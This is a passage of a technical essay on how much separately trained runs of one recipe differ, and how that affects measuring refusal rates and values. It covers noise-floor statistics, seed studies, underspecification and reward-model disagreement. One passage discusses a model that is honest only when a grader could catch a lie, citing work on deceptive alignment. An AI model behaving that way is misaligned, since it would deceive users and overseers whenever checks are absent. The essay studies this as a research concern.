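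*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports gains of this size on real tests. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models must differ by 11 points to be told apart if each answers every problem once and their standard errors are calculated separately. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over many answers lowers this to 2 to 4 points for typical pairs of models. The data all come from tests of correctness, so refusals and flattery may behave differently.

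### Separating measurement noise from run effects

To estimate the run effects, the developer needs several training runs of the same recipe. Suppose the developer trains five models with the predecessor's recipe, gives each model the same 1,000 prompts, and collects four answers per prompt from each.

1. Compute each model's refusal rate. Say the rates are 10.9%, 11.8%, 12.3%, 12.6% and 13.9%, with an average of 12.3%.
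2. Compute the variance between these rates. The squared deviations from the average add up to 4.86, and dividing by 4 (one less than the number of runs) gives 1.215 squared points. This is the observed variance, and it contains both run effects and measurement noise.
3. Work out how much variance the sampled answers would produce by themselves. A prompt with $r$ refusals among $K$ answers has a sample variance of $r(K-r)/(K(K-1))$. Say that in a typical run 820 prompts get four matching answers (variance 0), 120 split three to one (0.25) and 60 split evenly (0.33). The average is 0.05. Dividing by the 4,000 answers gives the variance of the whole rate, which is 0.125 squared points.
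4. Subtract. The run effects have a variance of $1.215 - 0.125 = 1.09$, so $\sigma_b$ is 1.04 points.

As a formula, for $M$ runs with rates $y_m$ and an average answer variance $\overline{s^2}$:

$$\hat\sigma_b^2 = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(y_m - \bar y)^2 - \frac{\overline{s^2}}{nK}$$

The third step needs at least two answers per prompt, since variance can't be estimated from a single answer. It is a mistake to subtract the square of the ordinary standard error, which most evaluation software prints. That figure includes variation from the choice of test prompts, which didn't contribute to the differences between the five models' rates because all five answered the same prompts. In the example, the ordinary standard error would be about 0.84 points, and subtracting its square would give a $\sigma_b$ of 0.71 instead of 1.04.

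The prompt-by-prompt method of the third step can't estimate the run effects either, because it would treat each prompt as if it had its own training run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* points out that this method requires the randomness to act independently on each question. That is true of sampled answers but not of a training seed, which affects all of a model's answers at once.

The models also need identical test conditions. If the developer tested each of the five runs on a different server, the differences of up to 3 points that Kaplan reported between servers would enter the estimate of $\sigma_b$, and the calculation would not show it.

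With the estimate in hand, the developer can see what further testing would achieve:

| Answers per prompt | Measurement noise $\sigma_e$ (points) | Run effects $\sigma_b$ (points) | Noise floor (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.04 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 1.04 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 1.04 | 2.9 |

Sampling a hundred times as many answers lowers the noise floor by only about a sixth. More prompts would run into the same limit. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, show this with a speech-recognition model that they fine-tuned with six seeds. They measured how unequal its error rates were across accents, first on 2,333 recordings, of which one accent had only 51, and then on 8,998. The larger test made the interval around a single run's score nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.273 to 1.219.

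Using more prompts slightly reduces one part of the variation between runs. Runs differ in which prompts they refuse, and these differences cancel more fully in a larger test. If a run's refusal rate on a single prompt typically differs by 10 points from what its overall rate would suggest, this adds about 0.3 points to the spread between runs on 1,000 prompts, and less on more.

The bigger weakness in the example is that it has only five runs. The 95% interval for the observed standard deviation of 1.10 points is therefore 0.66 to 3.2, which would put the noise floor at four answers per prompt anywhere between 1.8 and 8.9 points. With very few runs or very noisy tests, the subtraction can give a negative variance. This is usually reported as zero, but it means only that the data were too poor to show any run effects. If a developer can afford another run, it is generally a better use of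 leftover money than a hundredth answer to each prompt.

### Correlations lowered by noise

A tester can check whether two runs refuse the same prompts by estimating each model's refusal rate on every prompt and correlating the two lists. Sampling noise makes this correlation too low because it adds to the variance of both lists but not to their covariance, so even two copies of one model would correlate below 1.

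Spearman worked out a correction for this in 1904:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

The reliability $\rho$ of each list is the share of its variance that comes from true differences between prompts. Chang and colleagues, who use the correction in an experiment on the refusals of 150 models, collected 20 answers per prompt and estimated reliability by splitting them in half. They correlated the rates from the odd-numbered answers with the rates from the even-numbered ones. Since each half has only ten answers, that correlation $h$ understates the reliability of all 20, and the Spearman–Brown formula adjusts for it:

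$$\rho = \frac{2h}{1+h}$$

If the halves correlate at 0.80 in both models, each model's scores have a reliability of 0.89. Correcting for this raises an observed correlation of 0.72 between the models to 0.81. So about a third of the apparent disagreement was sampling noise, and the rest is a real difference between the models.

The correction removes only noise that is independent between the two models. A grader that misgrades the same kind of answer from both will make them look more alike than they are. Chang and colleagues worried about this because models from the same pretraining run often write nearly identical answers, which is partly why they compared the grader's labels with their own. The reliabilities are also estimates, and if they are too low, the corrected correlation will be too high and can even exceed 1.

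## Why two runs of one recipe differ, and by how much

A small difference between two runs can grow over thousands of training steps. Researchers have measured this growth directly, and a few groups have repeated the same pretraining several times to see how much the finished models differ.

### How a tiny difference grows

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, isolated the growth of a small difference between runs. They trained a network up to some step, copied it, and changed the copy's weights slightly. They then trained both networks to the end on the same batches in the same order, with deterministic arithmetic, so any final difference came from that change.

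Their main experiments used a small network that sorts photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, into ten classes. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to make the two networks reach different solutions. The same change 0.5% of the way through had a much smaller effect. After the halfway point, only changes about a tenth the size of the initial random weights still made a difference by their main measure.

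That measure is the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises when one blends the two networks' weights in varying proportions, compared with what the networks achieve separately. The plain distance between the weights is less informative, because one can reorder a network's units without changing its output. Kwok and colleagues therefore also reordered one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible, and the barrier didn't fall. A better matching method might lower it, though they think this unlikely. The networks' internal activations on the same images also differed more when the change came earlier or was larger. So the two networks probably compute different things.

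Neither the weight distance nor the barrier grew exponentially, although the paper's name for the effect suggests weather-like chaos, in which errors do grow that way. Larger batches, a wider and shallower network, and a longer warm-up (the period of small steps at the start) all made training less sensitive. Even with the wider, shallower network and the longer warm-up combined, a change at the very beginning of training still led to a barrier.

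Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, found that a tiny change to one weight produces almost as much variation as changing every seed, so the initial weights and the data order do not each contribute a separate share. He multiplied one weight by 1.001 early in training, and after 128 passes through the data the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images. Networks with entirely different seeds disagreed on 5.19%. Changing only the numerical precision of the first step had a similar effect, which is why even a rerun from an identical seed can come out differently.

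Small language models show a similar pattern. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports training a 300-million-parameter model five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the weights changed, and 0.0072 when only the order changed. If the two sources contributed independently, the combined standard deviation would have been about 0.0105. Five runs per condition is very few, but Jordan's comparison used thousands. Fixing the data order is therefore unlikely to lower the noise floor much.

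### Fifty pretraining runs

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest public set of repeated pretraining runs for this kind of model. It covers five sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size has the original run and nine new ones with different seeds, for a total of 50 runs. The seed changed both the initial weights and the composition of the batches.

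Average accuracy was generally consistent across seeds for models of the same size, but individual answers were less consistent. Cohen's kappa between seeds settled at about 0.5 on multiple-choice questions. If chance agreement is 25%, this means two runs pick the same answer about 62% of the time.

Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden loss spikes during training and finished with clearly lower accuracy than the others. Statistics of their weights had begun to deviate long before the accuracy fell, but van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably.

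Outliers like these are a problem for the bell-curve formula. Of the 45 pairs of runs at that size, 17 include at least one of the two bad runs, so a floor set to cover 95% of pairs would depend mostly on those two. A developer who always restarts a run after a loss spike is in effect using a different recipe, and can leave such runs out when calculating the floor.

The runs also varied considerably on three tests of gender bias and grammatical gender. Van der Wal and colleagues conjecture that this reflects unreliable tests more than real differences in bias. They may be right, since some of the tests are small. The explanation matters here because these tests are the closest thing in the study to a measure of values.

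### Kullback–Leibler divergence between seeds

A finer comparison uses the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token $s$. If these are $P(s)$ and $Q(s)$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_s P(s)\,\log_2\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}$$

KL divergence is zero if models $P$ and $Q$ agree completely, and grows as $Q$ gives less probability to the tokens that $P$ favours. Suppose $P$ opens its answer to a prompt with a refusal 80% of the time and $Q$ does so 60% of the time. Counting only whether the answer opens with a refusal, the divergence is $0.8\log_2(0.8/0.6) + 0.2\log_2(0.2/0.4)$, or 0.13 bits. Swapping the models gives 0.15 bits, so KL divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.

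*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimates the divergence between models from the probabilities that many models assign to the same 10,000 passages of text. Dividing the estimate by the length of the passages gives bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one English letter.

| Models compared | KL divergence (bits per byte) |
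|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in one run | 0.01–0.05 |
| Different seeds, 410 million parameters | about 0.1 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 0.15–1.7 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 (median) |
| Before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 (median) |
| Random pairs from one model family | 0.95 (median) |
| Random pairs from all families | 2.2 (median) |

Runs with different seeds are close together when measured by KL divergence on ordinary text, although Kishino and colleagues left out the two runs with loss spikes and took the fine-tuning and quantization figures from other models. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, often changes benchmark scores very little, yet here it moved the probabilities about four times as far as a new seed did. So this measure is a poor guide to how much two models' dispositions differ. Two models could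 agree on nearly all of this text and still treat dangerous requests differently.

The first two rows of the table support the earlier warning about checkpoints. Late in a run, a model's behaviour barely changes over 1,000 steps, while the difference between seeds is at least twice as large. Each run settles into its own behaviour fairly early, although its weights keep moving. At 410 million parameters, doubling the number of steps roughly doubles the squared distance the weights have travelled but raises the KL divergence by only about 11%.

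Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tracked when the seeds separate, using five of the PolyPythias seeds at each size. They found four phases:

1. Until about step 16, all the models still give nearly equal probability to every token, so they hardly differ.
2. From step 16 to 256, they become much more alike as they all learn how common each token is.
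3. From step 256 to about 2,000, they diverge sharply. They are starting to use the context of a word, and each does so in its own way, even though the loss falls in every run.
4. After that they slowly become more alike again, except for the smallest models, which never really do.

The fourth phase is uneven across tokens. Finished models agree well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" or "of". They agree less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they differ more than they did before training. An average over all tokens therefore hides much of the disagreement on content words.

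### Ten runs at 7 billion parameters

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) repeated pretraining with much larger models in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the seed for the initial weights. If Jordan's result holds at this size, changing that seed should produce nearly all of the run-to-run variation.

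Few groups have the computing power to do this. Each run took about $9 \times 10^{21}$ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. One Nvidia A100, a common training chip, running at half its top speed would need nearly two years to do that many.

The table gives the standard deviation of the ten final scores on five tests, and the noise floor that the bell-curve formula implies.

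| Test | Questions | Standard deviation (points) | Implied noise floor (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 10,042 | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14,042 | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 0.87 | 2.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 1.75 | 4.9 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 2.04 | 5.7 |

The same ten models have a noise floor of a third of a point on one test and nearly six points on another. The floor also depends on the test's format. The models were still guessing on MMLU when they had to choose a letter. When Madaan and colleagues scored the text of the answers instead, the models did better than chance and the standard deviation fell to 0.12.

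*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) also finds that the spread depends on the test. Three seeds of one configuration averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across a set of tasks, but their scores on a grammar test spanned 1.6 points. The training method under study seemed to harm grammar slightly with one seed and help it with another.

### Jordan's objection

In the table from the 7-billion-parameter runs, the tests with the fewest questions have the largest spread. This fits Jordan's argument that much of the variation between seeds comes from the finite size of the test set, and that the models are about equally good.

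One researcher trained a CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times. The accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. He then split the 10,000 test images in half and picked the quarter of runs that did best on the first half. On the second half, these runs beat the average by only 0.02 points. Their seeds had happened to suit the particular images in the first half.

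The reason is that different runs get different hard images wrong, and an error on one image says almost nothing about errors on others. A run's score is then like the average of many biased coin flips, which will vary a little even if no run is better than any other. Jordan calls the variance of the scores test-set variance. To get what he calls distribution-wise variance, the variance in accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images, he subtracts the part due to coin flips:

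$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{dist}} = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}(y) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right)$$

Here $y$ is a run's score on $n$ images and $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that get image $i$ wrong. The distribution-wise standard deviation is 0.033 points, less than a quarter of the test-set standard deviation of 0.149 points. For ImageNet, a larger image collection, the two figures were 0.034 and 0.118.

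Both quantities are useful for comparing a model with its successor. Two runs will differ by the test-set amount on a fixed set of 1,000 prompts, so the noise floor for that test has to include it. The distribution-wise figure applies to claims about how often the models refuse such requests in general.

The 7-billion-parameter runs allow a rough check on whether Jordan's result extends to language models. Madaan and colleagues report that the spread between seeds is generally well below the 95% interval of a single score. But that interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, and chance acting independently on each question can produce a spread of at most one standard error, so one standard error is the fair comparison. On COPA the seeds vary by about half a standard error, and chance on individual questions could explain all of it. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 6,511 difficult questions,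 the standard deviation between seeds averaged 0.87 points over the course of training, against a standard error of about 0.55. At least 0.68 points of it must come from runs being better or worse across many questions at once. Ten runs leave this figure imprecise, but it is some evidence that language model runs differ by more than chance on individual questions would produce, even on ordinary tests.

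Jordan reports exceptions. When he stopped CIFAR-10 training after four passes through the data, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 0.56 points on the test set and 0.52 on the underlying distribution, so almost all the variation reflected real differences in accuracy between runs. Developers usually train a language model on most of its pretraining texts only once or a few times, and it's unclear whether that resembles his short training runs or his long ones.

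BERT-Large is another exception. Jordan fine-tuned it and the smaller BERT-Base 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. For BERT-Base, the standard deviation was 0.80 points on the test set but only 0.21 distribution-wise. For BERT-Large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Training BERT-Large was unstable, and a bad run was bad on any set of sentences. The two failed PolyPythias runs look like the same kind of case, and they raise the possibility that runs fall into distinct groups.

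### Whether larger models diverge less

Fehlauer and colleagues found some evidence that runs of larger models became alike again faster in the fourth phase of training. Their five runs at 410 million parameters included one of the two with loss spikes, so the trend among healthy runs may be stronger than it looks. They suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn stable probabilities.

But their largest model is tiny by current standards, and other results point the other way. The only failed PolyPythias runs occurred at the largest size, and BERT-Large was far less stable than BERT-Base. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that the random seed can still shift benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 points in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. That result is hard to compare with the 7-billion-parameter runs, which used more data, from different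 sources, and were scored on different tests. A fair comparison would repeat one recipe at several sizes well above 410 million parameters and score all the runs the same way, which none of these studies did. Runs of larger models probably agree more on ordinary text as long as training stays stable, but that would not show that their refusals or honesty vary less.

### Outside the training distribution

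Jordan points out that his reassuring result does not carry over to unfamiliar data. He trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet photographs and tested them on five sets of images. The networks were almost equally good on the standard test images, where the distribution-wise standard deviation was 0.034 points. It was 0.071 on ImageNet-V2, a newer set meant to resemble the standard one, and 0.179 on ObjectNet and 0.181 on ImageNet-R, which both differ markedly from the training photographs. On ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings, it was 0.257, more than seven times the figure for the standard test images.

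A spread of 0.257 points is still small in absolute terms, and would give a noise floor of about 0.7 points. But these figures come from the accuracy of image classifiers, and refusals could well vary more. Coin-flip errors cancel over a large test only because they are independent. If one run produces a model that classifies slightly more kinds of request as dangerous, that model will refuse more often across many unfamiliar requests, and adding prompts will not average out the difference.

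A run's accuracy on one kind of unfamiliar image also predicted little about its accuracy on another. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch explained 14% of the variance in accuracy on ImageNet-R, probably because both contain many drawings. For every other pair of test sets, the figure was below 1%. If the same is true of dispositions, a developer who finds that two runs behave alike on unfamiliar medical questions learns very little about how they compare on long programming tasks.

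## Equal test scores, different behaviour in new situations

Jordan's image classifiers differed by only fractions of a point on unfamiliar pictures, but other researchers have found gaps of tens of points between runs that score about the same on the usual test.

### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which the developer keeps back for testing and which is of the same kind as the training data. These models may still behave differently on other data, and the held-out test gives the developer no reason to prefer one of them.

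They introduce the idea with a standard model of an epidemic, in which the number of infected people $I$ changes as

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \left(\beta\,\frac{S}{N} - \frac{1}{D}\right) I$$

Here $S$ is the number of people who can still catch the disease, $N$ is the population, $\beta$ is the rate at which an infected person infects others, and $D$ is how long an infection lasts. In the first weeks nearly everyone can still catch the disease, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and cases grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. If cases grow by 10% a day, $\beta$ could be 0.2 with infections lasting 10 days, or 0.6 with infections lasting 2 days. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but about 15% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 1.5% with the second. A program that starts from a guess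 and improves it in small steps will settle on whichever well-fitting pair it reaches, so its forecast of the peak depends on an arbitrary starting point.

A neural network has far more adjustable numbers than this and can fit the same data in many more ways. Underspecification is only one reason models fail in new situations. The training data can also push every run towards the same wrong rule, in which case repeating the run gives the same failure.

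### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) added a small classifier to a single pretrained BERT and fine-tuned the combination 100 times. Only the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples differed between runs.

The models had to decide whether one sentence guarantees the truth of another. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not guarantee "The lawyer visited the doctor". A model that answers yes whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second would get this pair wrong, but it can still get many of the training pairs right.

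On a familiar test of 9,815 pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs, and there were 526 pairs that all 100 got wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test designed to catch shortcuts based on word overlap and sentence structure. It has six main categories with five subcategories each. Accuracy was reasonably consistent across runs in five of the main categories. It ranged from 5% to 55% in the sixth, where the second sentence rearranges words from the first and the right answer is no.

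| Subcategory | Example (the right answer is no) | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–object swap | The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Preposition | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. → The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. → The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
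| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. → The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

A model that scores 0% on swaps answers yes every time, and random guessing would score 50%. So most runs relied heavily on the shortcut, and even the best run still relied on it to some extent.

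Jordan's coin-flip argument can't explain this spread. Independent errors on as few as 100 pairs would give a standard deviation of at most 5 points, but the standard deviation for swaps was 17. The noise floor for swaps would be nearly 50 points by the bell-curve formula. On the familiar test, no two of the 100 models were more than 1.2 points apart.

Stable behaviour was not always correct, since all 100 models failed on passives. A category's average can also be stable across models when part of the category is not. Scores on one of the five "consistent" categories ranged only from 3% to 24%, but scores on a subcategory of it, with sentences like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", ranged from 14% to 70%.

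McCoy and colleagues think many different solutions have about equally low loss, so small differences, such as the order of training examples, decide which one a run reaches. Other researchers have since found that these models fall into distinct groups in weight space.

### The stress tests of D'Amour and colleagues

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same pattern in several fields. They trained sets of models that differed only in something arbitrary, usually the seed, and confirmed that the models in each set scored alike on held-out data. They then ran stress tests on each model to probe properties that users would want but that the held-out test doesn't measure. If the models differ much more on a stress test than on held-out data, the training procedure has not determined the property being tested.

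Fifty separately trained copies of an ImageNet photo classifier were almost equally accurate on the standard test images, but their accuracy varied more than ten times as much on pixelated versions of those images.

Two other tests used medical images. Models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data. Models for recognizing skin conditions differed more on some skin types than they did overall.

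Another set of models predicted acute kidney injury from hospital records. These records show when staff ordered laboratory tests, which depends on hospital routine as well as on how ill the patient is. When D'Amour and colleagues changed the timing and the laboratory data, models with similar held-out scores were affected to different degrees, apparently because some relied more on the routine than others.

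For language, they pretrained BERT with five seeds and fine-tuned each result with 20 more, which gave 100 models per task. They measured how strongly each model associated occupations with men or women, then correlated this with the actual share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. This stress test comes closest to values, since a developer may well care whether a model relies on gender stereotypes. But the correlation measures how closely the associations follow employment figures, not how strong they are, so a model with very weak associations could still score 0.7.

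Le and Cao (2026) report an even larger contrast in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. They trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits and stopped each one when it reached 99.4% accuracy. For 100 images per network, a verification program tried to prove that no pixel change below a certain size could alter the network's answer. Across the networks, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, while the share of images with a successful proof had a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points at the most variable setting.

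They also repeated Jordan's check by splitting the images into two halves. For digits, the correlation between the networks' scores on the two halves was at least 0.97, so the networks differed consistently and not because of luck with particular images. For photographs of frost on Mars, the correlation fell as low as 0.31. The program had only five minutes per image, so some networks may just have been harder to verify.

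### Six seeds of a speech model

Ginjala and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a much more modern system. They took Granite-Speech-2B, a released speech-recognition model built on a language model, and fine-tuned it with six seeds on 460 hours of clearly recorded audiobooks. They measured the word error rate, which is roughly the number of wrong, missing or extra words per 100 words spoken.

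On new audiobook recordings, the six models' error rates were within 0.04 points of each other. On Common Voice, a collection with a different mix of speakers and recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points. A developer who picked the seed with the lowest error rate on audiobooks would have picked the one with the highest error rate on Common Voice.

Common Voice is harder as well as less familiar, and hard tests leave more room for variation. To separate the two effects, Ginjala and colleagues divided each standard deviation by the average error rate. The ratio was 1.1% on easy audiobook recordings, 4.7% on difficult ones and 18.6% on Common Voice. Difficulty therefore explains part of the increase, and unfamiliarity probably explains most of it.

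All six runs began with identical weights, so the seed could affect training only through data order and dropout. At least 78% of the spread in the tested fairness measures remained when dropout was turned off. In a repeat of the main comparison on an 8-billion-parameter version, three seeds spanned 0.06 points on familiar speech and 2.66 on Common Voice. Part of the drop from 8.57 to 2.66 comes from using fewer seeds, because three runs usually cover a narrower range than six.

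The seeds also affected which speakers had higher error rates. In another test set, Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group, and that rate varied by 4.68 points across the six runs. The 95% interval a developer would have reported for a single run was only 1.76 points wide.

### The argument from these results to values

None of these experiments measured honesty or concern about harm. The case for applying them to an assistant's values runs roughly as follows:

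1. Training and testing check a model's values only in some situations.
2. The checks leave its behaviour in other situations open.
3. Runs differ in the behaviour that is left open.
4. So runs of one recipe may differ in their values.

No developer can test a model in every conversation, and in some conversations a grader can't tell whether the model's answer is true. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that most modern alignment techniques work by shaping the distribution of training data, which only indirectly shapes how a model generalizes. On this view, a model learns a principle such as "be honest" mainly from examples. If graders reward true answers and punish the lies they catch, a model that is always honest would receive exactly the same rewards as one that is honest only when a grader could catch a lie.

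Training on a finite set of examples still constrains how a model behaves in new situations, and models generalize well in many ways. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) tuned language models to match the spread of people's answers, for example in surveys. The match carried over to new questions in the same domain, but whether it carried over to another topic depended on how the two topics were related, as politics and trust in institutions are. Some models also lost creative ability, although they weren't trained to. So training seems to determine behaviour fairly well in situations similar to the training data, and less reliably in distant ones. This evidence concerns tuning in general, not differences between seeds.

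### Open behaviour that comes out the same every time

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that behaviour left open by the training data will vary by run. Even when the data allow several behaviours, the training method may favour one of them, a tendency researchers call an inductive bias. *Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment* explains that inductive biases determine which of the equally good models a training process will produce. If the bias is strong enough, every run ends up with the same behaviour.

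Separately trained models can turn out much the same even where the task or training data leaves the choice open. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 100 networks of each of six types, trained on data that fitted two different rules. In some types, every network learned the same rule, while in others some networks strongly preferred one rule and some the other. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) gives an example from language models, though of a trivial disposition, using tasks such as picking a random number. Nothing in such a task determines which numbers a model should favour, but a pattern of answers already present in one family's base model could predict what a separately developed family would settle on after fine-tuning.

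Training runs can all reach the same bad outcome. *You Are What You Eat* points to a theory in which learning sometimes favours a simpler, less accurate model over a more complex, accurate one. It warns that, because human values are complicated, many training sets could lead models to learn a simplistic and dangerous substitute. If every run learned the same substitute, the noise floor would be low and all the models would have the same bad values.

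*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* asks whether properties like a model's goal or its deceptiveness would vary across runs. If path dependence is high, small changes in training can lead to models that generalize differently. If it is low, later stages of training erase early differences, and the resulting models are much the same. The essay is mostly agnostic. One commenter would bet on almost no path dependence for most current architectures, because results replicate so well. Another comment points out that it would take a lot of evidence to show that two models behave alike on practically all inputs. That caution seems right, since the 100 BERT models performed almost identically on the familiar test but differed greatly elsewhere.

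Some runs also never settle on one way of behaving in new situations. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) trained language models on data that fit either a rule about grammatical structure or one about word order. Accuracy on familiar sentences was consistent across seeds and stable throughout training. On unfamiliar sentences, some runs settled on one of the two rules, while others kept swinging between them. When a run keeps swinging, its behaviour in new situations depends on the checkpoint as well as the seed. So although late Pythia checkpoints differ little on ordinary text, their behaviour in unfamiliar situations may not have stabilized.

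### Does wide pretraining leave less open?

Repeated runs of a modern assistant might differ much less than repeated runs of BERT. Modern assistants are trained on a large part of what people have written, so few situations are completely new to them. That text includes many examples of honesty and dishonesty, so they may not need post-training to learn what honesty means. BERT was trained on much less text, and then on a single task with a convenient shortcut.

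Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models tend to become alike again faster, which is some evidence for this. The seed also mattered less in Ginjala and colleagues' speech models when they increased the fine-tuning data from 460 to 960 hours and made it more varied. At 460 hours, the seed caused more variation than changing how strongly the model compresses audio in 23 of 30 fairness comparisons. At 960 hours, it did so in only 6 of 30.

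More data alone didn't reduce the variation between seeds. Training on 460 hours of clear audiobook speech instead of 100 increased the variation by a factor of 1.37, and going through the 460 hours three times instead of once increased it again. The variety of the data may matter more than the amount, but the direct test of this was inconclusive.

Broad pretraining doesn't eliminate the variation either. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 30 classifiers from one network that had been pretrained on about 300 million images. These were far more accurate on the stress tests than the ordinary ImageNet classifiers, but their accuracy on low-contrast images still varied more than ten times as much as on the standard test. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on a huge collection of captioned images, to judge whether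 two shapes are the same. Only the order of the training data varied between seeds. In the two versions that generalized best, most of the five seeds did well on all three unfamiliar test sets, but one or two did substantially worse on all three.

A broadly pretrained model may contain what it needs to learn the right rule, but some fine-tuning runs will still miss it. If the same is true of assistants, a model that knows what honesty is could still be honest in different situations after different post-training runs. But results from five seeds of an image model are weak evidence about assistants.

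### Classifiers and assistants

The other objection is that most of these models are classifiers with one narrow task. A BERT model that fails on swapped sentences lacks a skill, which doesn't suggest that its values differ from those of a model that passes. Likewise, an assistant that refuses more often may just be worse at recognizing harmless questions.

A difference in values should show up across many related situations, and the evidence that differences between runs do so is mixed. Jordan's networks showed little consistency across unfamiliar sets of images, which suggests scattered quirks, but the weak CLIP runs were weak on all three unfamiliar sets. If assistants are like Jordan's networks, repeated runs would produce models with different odd habits but broadly the same character. An occasional run could be less honest in general if assistants are more like CLIP.

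Reward models are closer to assistants than classifiers are. A reward model estimates how much people would like an answer, and developers use its scores to train assistants by reinforcement learning. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained a language model with five random seeds and fine-tuned each of the five resulting models with five more. This produced 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. One task used people's judgements of which reply was more helpful.

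The 25 reward models matched held-out human judgements almost equally often, with a standard deviation of at most 0.7 points on the helpfulness task. Eisenstein and colleagues had the models choose the best of 16 answers. On the helpfulness task and a summarization task, two models from different pretraining runs chose different answers more than half the time, at every model size. Some of that disagreement is harmless, since several answers may be about equally good. But models from other pretraining runs gave the chosen answers significantly lower scores than the model that had picked them, and this gap persisted in the larger models.

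In the summarization task, the reward models disagreed more after one of them was used for reinforcement learning, because the trained model adapted to what that particular reward model scored highly. A chance difference between reward models can therefore carry over to the assistant. If a developer trains a new reward model for every successor, repeating only the reinforcement learning would underestimate the noise floor.

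Some errors were the same across runs. The helpfulness reward models all scored formulaic answer formats too highly, and assistants trained with them overused those formats even when Eisenstein and colleagues combined the scores of five reward models. Averaging over runs removes only the errors that differ between them.

These results make it plausible that training runs of an assistant differ in value-relevant behaviour, particularly where graders seldom check it. They don't show how large the differences are, because a reward model only scores answers and doesn't itself give users truthful or untruthful ones. Measuring the size of the differences requires repeated training runs of models that answer requests, as Chang and colleagues did for refusals.

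## When repeated runs fall into distinct groups: loss basins and linear connectivity

The 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned scored nearly the same on the familiar test but very differently on sentences with rearranged words. The runs could be spread along a continuous scale, or the recipe could produce a few distinct kinds of model, depending on chance. The bell-curve formula for the noise floor suits only the continuous case and can be badly wrong if runs fall into groups.

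Most experiments have too few runs to distinguish these cases using scores alone, so researchers have also looked for groups in the models' weights.

### The line between two models

Kwok and colleagues compared runs by the loss barrier between them. To calculate it for two models with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, one mixes the weights in varying proportions:

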